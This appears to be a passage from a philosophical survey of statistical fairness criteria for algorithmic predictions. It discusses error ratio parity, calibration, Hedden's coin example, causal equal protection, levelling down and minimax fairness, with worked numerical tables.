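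Lazar and Stone argue that cameras, censuses and medical research tend to work better for advantaged people because their designers treat those people as the normal case. A model that inherits this pattern partly results from past injustice and helps to sustain it. They think the wrong is worse when the poor performance is easier to avoid, when its cause is more objectionable, and when the organization endorsing the model is more powerful. For example, software that monitors students during exams may work worse on darker skin partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the normal case. They consider the injustice smaller when the gap in performance comes from infra-marginality, meaning that the groups have different distributions of risk.

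They keep predictions separate from decisions partly to avoid circular reasoning. A bank that justifies a refusal by pointing to a prediction can't also judge the prediction by whether it leads to the right refusals. Since performance still depends on the threshold, they recommend testing a model across a range of reasonable thresholds. It remains unclear how large a loss is "disproportionate" and which measure of performance to use.

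### The balance between the two errors

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that predictive parity is the wrong measure of fairness because it concerns what to believe about someone with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do to them. Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the FPR to the FNR across groups instead, and calls equality of this ratio "error ratio parity".

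Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a terrorist, while criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting an innocent person. We could describe each policy by how confident officials must be before acting, or by the ratio between the two kinds of error. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict Black defendants, we would call it racial discrimination. Hellman argues that applying different error ratios to the two races would also be discrimination.

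Hellman illustrates the measure with an exam that is meant to identify students who know the material.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, got an A | 60 | 16 |
| Prepared, got a C | 6 | 22 |
| Unprepared, got an A | 20 | 5 |
| Unprepared, got a C | 14 | 57 |
| Share of As that are correct | 75% | 76% |
| Share of Cs that are correct | 70% | 72% |
| FPR (unprepared students who got an A) | 59% | 8% |
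| FNR (prepared students who got a C) | 9% | 58% |

A grade means almost the same thing for both sexes, yet most prepared men get a C and most unprepared women get an A. Hellman rejects the idea that benefits to other men could make up for this. If the exam holds back skilled men, unskilled men who never took it may face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. Hellman is replying to the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who would judge a crime prediction tool by its effects on a whole racial minority, including potential victims.

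Hellman doesn't claim that the unequal ratios prove the exam unfair. The same confidence threshold can produce different ratios of error rates in different groups, just as it can produce different ratios of error counts, which treatment equality compares. Groups can also have equal ratios of counts but unequal ratios of rates. In the 2,000-person example, a lower threshold gave group B the same ratio of misses to false alarms as group A, but the FPR was three times the FNR in A and three quarters of the FNR in B.

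Hellman treats an unequal error ratio as a reason to look further, especially when the worse-off group has a history of mistreatment. The records may be inaccurate, and it may be worth paying for better ones. They may also be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. For example, childhood abuse may predict reoffending, but a parole board that keeps people in prison longer because they were abused is using one wrong done to them as grounds for treating them worse. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. It is a strong objection to some uses of accurate data, but it doesn't depend on the error ratio, since a board could compound an injustice even if the ratio were the same for every group.

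### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, challenges nearly all of these criteria with one example. Each person is randomly given a biased coin, labeled with its exact chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads, using the chance on the label as the person's score and predicting heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

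Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the rates on their labels, ten land heads in each room.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average score of people whose coin landed heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin landed tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
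| FPR | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| FNR | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| FDR | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| FOR | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Hedden considers eleven criteria, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. These counts also violate two criteria that aren't on the list, AUC parity and equality of the xAUCs, which are 0.90 and 0.70. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results don't explain the failures. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50-50. Hedden holds that the algorithm is perfectly fair and concludes that none of the ten criteria it violates can be necessary for fairness.

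The argument is valid, because one fair algorithm with unequal FPRs is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require equal ones. But this refutes only a requirement that applies to all groups in all circumstances, which few people would defend. Any imperfect classifier has unequal error rates for some pair of groups, such as the people it got right and the people it got wrong. The example is consistent with a narrower requirement, such as equal FPRs between races when a false positive sends someone to jail.

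Hedden could reply that the algorithm is perfectly fair, so the gap doesn't count against it at all. But a similar gap between races may still matter. Lazar and Stone object that hypothetical cases can leave out the features that cause an injustice. They think the coin example would seem less fair if people played repeatedly, with real benefits and burdens at stake, and even less fair if one room held members of an oppressed group.

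### Does calibration deserve its exemption?

The algorithm couldn't have failed calibration, because each score is the coin's true chance of landing heads. Its success is therefore also weaker support for calibration as a fairness criterion than it seems. Hedden argues separately that without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups.

Hedden mentions a variation in which the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. A calibrated algorithm has to use room membership. Giving everyone a score of 0.2 would treat everybody identically but violate calibration. Hedden would rather give up the ban on using group membership than give up calibration. But someone who thinks the uniform score is fair could use Hedden's own method to reject calibration.

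Other philosophers doubt the exemption too. Loi and Heitz's *Is calibration a fairness requirement* (2022) describes one case where unequal calibration is unfair and another where it isn't. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that nobody thinks a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, so it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) defends a related criterion, on which a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across demographic groups, and holds that this is the only formal test of procedural fairness. Hedden's algorithm fails that test, because a prediction of heads is right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B.

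### The student who wanted to change sections

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal claims do not imply equal error rates. In Long's example, a fallible teacher grades papers that deserve either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives ten Bs in section 1, two of them wrong, and twenty in section 2, four of them wrong, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. Counting a B as a positive, the false positive rate is 2 out of 20 (10%) in section 1 and 4 out of 10 (40%) in section 2.

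Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get this wrong grade as a deserving student in section 1. Long answers that Filbert would have gained nothing by changing sections, because the teacher grades both the same way, and anyone who gets a B in either section has a 20% chance of having deserved an A. Long argues that if people in the group with the higher FPR have no reason to wish they belonged to the other group, the gap gives them no complaint of unfairness, and without a complaint there is no unfairness to the group.

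One set of grading standards can produce Long's numbers only if the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers than those in section 1 do. In both sections, the teacher recognizes 80% of the papers that deserve a B. If the teacher also marked down 10% of the papers that deserve an A in both sections, section 2 would get 17 Bs, 16 of them correct. The FPRs would then be equal, and a B would be right 94% of the time in section 2 and 80% in section 1. Under Long's numbers, Filbert's paper would still get the same grade in either section. But if section 2 were full of students writing in a foreign language, they could reasonably ask why their A papers so often got Bs.

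Long also argues that fairness gives no reason to make the changes that equal FPRs would require. The teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1. Similarly, suppose a city pays a cash benefit to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. Black defendants have a higher measured base rate, so equalizing the FPR would mean setting a higher risk threshold for them and denying some of them money that equally risky white defendants receive.

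This is a good argument against adjusting thresholds automatically, but it shows less about the gap in FPRs. The teacher could instead reread the borderline papers, and the city could collect better information. Long assumes that equalizing FPRs means changing thresholds, and that a calibrated score always gives the group with the higher base rate a higher FPR. The calibrated score with equal error rates in the section on how the criteria relate is a counterexample to the second assumption.

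Long suspects that the intuition for equal FPRs comes from cases without uncertainty. Suppose a caving trip has room for 120 of the 150 people who are short enough to go, and the organizers know who those 150 are. A fair lottery excludes each of them with the same probability, 20%, whatever their sex. But a court doesn't know which defendants are harmless, and Long thinks fairness consists in properly weighing the two possible mistakes for each person. If a wrongful detention is four times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold for detention should be 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. If detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, so that wrongfully detaining them is nine times as bad as wrongfully releasing them, their threshold should be 90%. The difference in harm makes the different thresholds fair, even if the groups have the same base rate.

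Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. A gap between groups can be a sign of miscalibration, and each wrongful detention may do more damage in a community that already suffers many of them.

### Replies to the coins and the papers

Hedden's and Long's examples group people by room and class section, which have no history of oppression and play no part in people's lives. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, accept that this weakens the examples, but they adapt another, by the philosopher Fabian Beigang, that uses religion. A trial system treats youth as evidence of violent crime. Christians tend to be younger than Muslims in one county and older in another. The system then has a higher false conviction rate for Christians in the first county and for Muslims in the second, although it seems odd to call it biased against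 both groups.

A different reply is that the coin example gives the algorithm information that real predictors lack. In the example, each individual's coin gives that person's exact chance. A credit score or a risk tool instead infers a person's chance from what happened to similar people. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that these are morally different kinds of prediction, so a fair example of the first can't show what fairness requires of the second. On this view, judging people by the record of similar people fails to treat them as individuals, and group fairness criteria can ensure that the resulting harms and benefits fall proportionately on different groups.

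This reply limits Hedden's conclusion but doesn't establish that error rates must be equal, since proportionate shares might mean equal FPRs, equal FDRs or something else. Hedden also offers a version without coins, in which real people are randomly assigned to two rooms and a well-calibrated algorithm predicts something about them, such as whether they will default on a loan. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm has not wronged anyone because of their room. The example therefore works without knowing each person's exact chances, as long as the rooms are irrelevant.

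Hedden accepts the reply that a violated criterion may still be evidence of unfairness. For example, unequal false positive rates might indicate that an algorithm uses a stand-in for race. The strength of the evidence depends on the base rates and on how many cases in each group are clear or borderline.

### Prediction, allocation and matched pairs

Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that people who search for a single fairness criterion mix up two problems. Predictions can be systematically wrong about a group, and decisions can distribute goods unjustly even if the predictions are sound. The problems need different solutions, so a lender with an accurate model might still have to change whom it lends to.

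The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Beigang's 2023 proposal for reconciling predictive parity with equalized odds. An auditor compares matched pairs of people from different groups who are alike in every respect except group membership. In an invented example, suppose a risk tool flags all young defendants, 60% of young defendants and 20% of old ones reoffend, and 80% of group A is young, compared with 20% of group B.

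| | Group A | Group B | Either group after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 67% | 11% | 33% |
| FNR | 8% | 57% | 25% |
| FDR | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| FOR | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last column shows the groups after matching by age, so that half of each is young. Their base rates are then equal, and both criteria hold. The original gaps in FPR and FNR came entirely from the groups' different age makeup.

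Matching addresses the impossibility results by changing the population to which the criteria apply. It also depends on which variables the auditor matches on. Matching on age is relatively uncontroversial, but matching on past arrests would hide any bias in who gets arrested. Some philosophers doubt that matched pairs exist for race and sex. If part of being socially male is having teachers steer you towards mathematics, matching men and women by university subject removes part of the difference the auditor wanted to examine.

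### Causal equal protection

Di Bello and colleagues propose a criterion they call causal equal protection: people should not face unequal risks of misclassification because of a protected or socially important characteristic. They state it in the do-calculus, a notation that distinguishes what would happen if someone changed a variable from what we observe among people who already differ in it.

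Under this principle, there is no unfairness in the examples of the rooms, the class sections and the two counties, because moving someone to another room wouldn't change their coin, and changing someone's religion wouldn't change their age. The principle can also reveal bias that equal error rates hide. Di Bello and colleagues describe a jury that convicts Black defendants more readily than white ones, and prosecutors who bring weak cases against Black people but only strong cases against white people.

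Suppose a jury tries 20 innocent white defendants and convicts four of them, an FPR of 20%. It also tries 60 innocent Black defendants. It acquits 30 of them because the evidence against them is very weak. The evidence against the other 30 is as strong as the evidence against the white defendants, and the jury convicts 12, so the FPR is 12 out of 60, again 20%. But among innocent people facing equally strong evidence, the jury convicts 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white ones. Equal FPRs are therefore not sufficient for fairness either.

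A trait can causally influence a person's risk of wrongful conviction without making that risk unfair. If a burglar left size 10 footprints, for example, only innocent people who wear size 10 shoes are at risk. Di Bello and colleagues distinguish evidence that the crime itself produced, such as footprints, from evidence that merely predicts crime, such as a violent childhood. Predictive traits are especially concerning when discrimination helps to cause them. If discrimination in hiring lowers a minority's income, and a court treats low income as evidence of guilt, minority status affects the verdict through income. The principle may even require a decision-maker to use group membership explicitly if doing so equalizes the risks.

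*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a related test of whether evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. According to the paper, a predictive policing algorithm fails this test and a camera-based system passes it, so punishing people based on the algorithm's output is more objectionable than punishing them based on the camera system's.

These approaches fit our judgments about the examples better than equal error rates do, but they are much harder to apply. Calculating an FPR requires only a table of outcomes, whereas applying causal equal protection requires an account of what causes what. Such an account is especially difficult to give for race because, as Di Bello and colleagues acknowledge, changing a person's race would probably change many other things about them.

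### Equal standing instead of equal accuracy

Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, rejects equal accuracy as a goal and starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality. In this theory, a society is equal when its members can relate to each other as moral equals and take full part in democracy, which requires certain basic capabilities. Pretrial detention can damage those capabilities more in Black communities than in white ones, because American society is already unjust. Zhang concludes that any risk tools courts use should give Black defendants lower scores.

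On this view, equal accuracy isn't sufficient for fairness, since an equally accurate tool may still harm one group more. It isn't necessary either, because lowering one group's scores may make accuracy unequal. Zhang also doubts that accuracy measures what matters even within one group. The tools predict crime before trial, but detaining low- and moderate-risk defendants for a few days is associated with more crime later. A correct prediction can therefore lead to a decision that makes the public less safe.

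Lowering a group's scores has the same effect as raising its threshold, so Zhang's proposal resembles what Long would allow if detention harms Black defendants more. But Long would keep the scores calibrated and change the threshold openly, so a judge could more easily see how much weight the court gives the extra harm. Both arguments depend on evidence about how detention affects people, which error rates don't measure.

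### Levelling down

If a criterion measures only the gap between groups, a classifier can meet it by performing worse for the group it serves better. Pedestrian classifier C3 equalized its error rates while making more mistakes than a coin toss would on average, and equalized odds can force a lender to predict as badly for every group as for the one it predicts worst. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell made this objection to fair machine learning in 2023, borrowing the term levelling down from moral philosophy. If a cancer test finds 90% of tumours in one group and 70% in another, ignoring some positive results in the first group would make the rates equal, but more people would die and nobody would be better off.

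Enforcing a fairness criterion can harm the group it was supposed to protect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* considers university admissions and finds that several popular criteria would produce a class both less diverse and less well prepared than policies designed for those goals. One criterion would require admitting all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. Small, Sokol and colleagues point out in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that adjusting predictions to equalize groups can also conflict with treating similar individuals alike. Two applicants with nearly identical scores can end up with very different chances of a loan.

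A defender of equality can answer that levelling down sometimes helps someone. When people compete for a fixed number of jobs, recognizing fewer good candidates from one group leaves more places for another. Hardt and colleagues also argued that making a lender bear the losses from poor predictions gives it a reason to improve them. Neither answer works for the cancer test, because patients aren't competing for a diagnosis and a hospital could fund better research without missing tumours in the meantime.

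### Improving the worst-off group

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell recommend levelling up, for example by setting a minimum level of performance that a system must reach for every group. A related approach, minimax fairness, chooses the classifier f whose highest group error is as low as possible:

minimize over f: max_g error_g(f).

An invented example compares the two goals.

| Classifier | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap | Highest error |
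|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 25% |
| Levelled down | 25% | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| Retrained | 12% | 20% | 8 points | 20% |

The levelled-down classifier does best on equality and the retrained one on minimax. Minimax alone doesn't distinguish the original from the levelled-down version, because both have a highest group error of 25%. Telling them apart requires an extra rule against making any group worse off when no other group benefits.

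Minimax can also require a large increase in one group's error for a tiny reduction in another's. If another classifier had errors of 19% in A and 19.9% in B, it would be chosen over the retrained one under minimax, even though it would add seven points to A's error to reduce B's by a tenth of a point. Under Lazar and Stone's principle, that trade would be disproportionate. The choice of which error to minimize also matters. Minimizing the highest FNR alone is easy, because a classifier that flags everybody has an FNR of zero in every group. Minimizing total error prevents this but counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it has the same weaknesses as accuracy.

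A ranking version raises the lowest AUC, which avoids the problem of flagging everybody. In 2023, Zhenhuan Yang and co-authors proposed a minimax method that covers both within-group and cross-group AUCs. The within-group AUCs for the eight hospital patients were already 1, so a method that used only those figures would do nothing about the xAUC of 0.

Fong and colleagues compared two rules for collecting extra facts, and their results are some evidence that raising the lower AUC works better in practice than shrinking the gap between AUCs.

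### Which objections apply to AUC parity

Some of the objections concern thresholds, so they don't apply to a criterion that has none.

| Objection | Error rates at a threshold | AUC parity |
|---|---|---|
| A fair algorithm can violate it (coins and rooms) | Applies | Applies |
| Changing groups would not change how anyone is treated | Applies | Applies |
| Meeting it may require unfair thresholds | Applies | Does not apply |
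| The ratio of errors does not show how anyone weighed them | Applies to ratios | Does not apply |
| Equal figures can hide bias against a group | Applies | Applies |
| Levelling down can satisfy it | Applies | Applies |

Long's cash benefit example has no direct counterpart for AUC parity, because moving a group's threshold doesn't change its AUC. For the same reason, AUC parity can hold despite a bias that comparing FPRs would reveal, such as extra points added to every Black defendant's score.

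The argument for equal error rates is also harder to apply to the AUC. A wrong ranking burdens nobody until someone acts on it, and many misranked pairs still receive the same decision because both scores fall on the same side of the threshold. No individual faces a risk equal to one minus the AUC. Lazar and Stone's argument is a better basis for comparing AUCs because it concerns how well a model performs for each group, whatever decisions follow. But it supports raising a disadvantaged group's AUC, not making the AUCs equal.

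These goals conflict in the coin example. No method could rank the people in room B better than the labels do, so AUC parity can be achieved only by ranking the people in room A worse, for instance by hiding some of their labels, whereas a minimax method would leave the algorithm unchanged.
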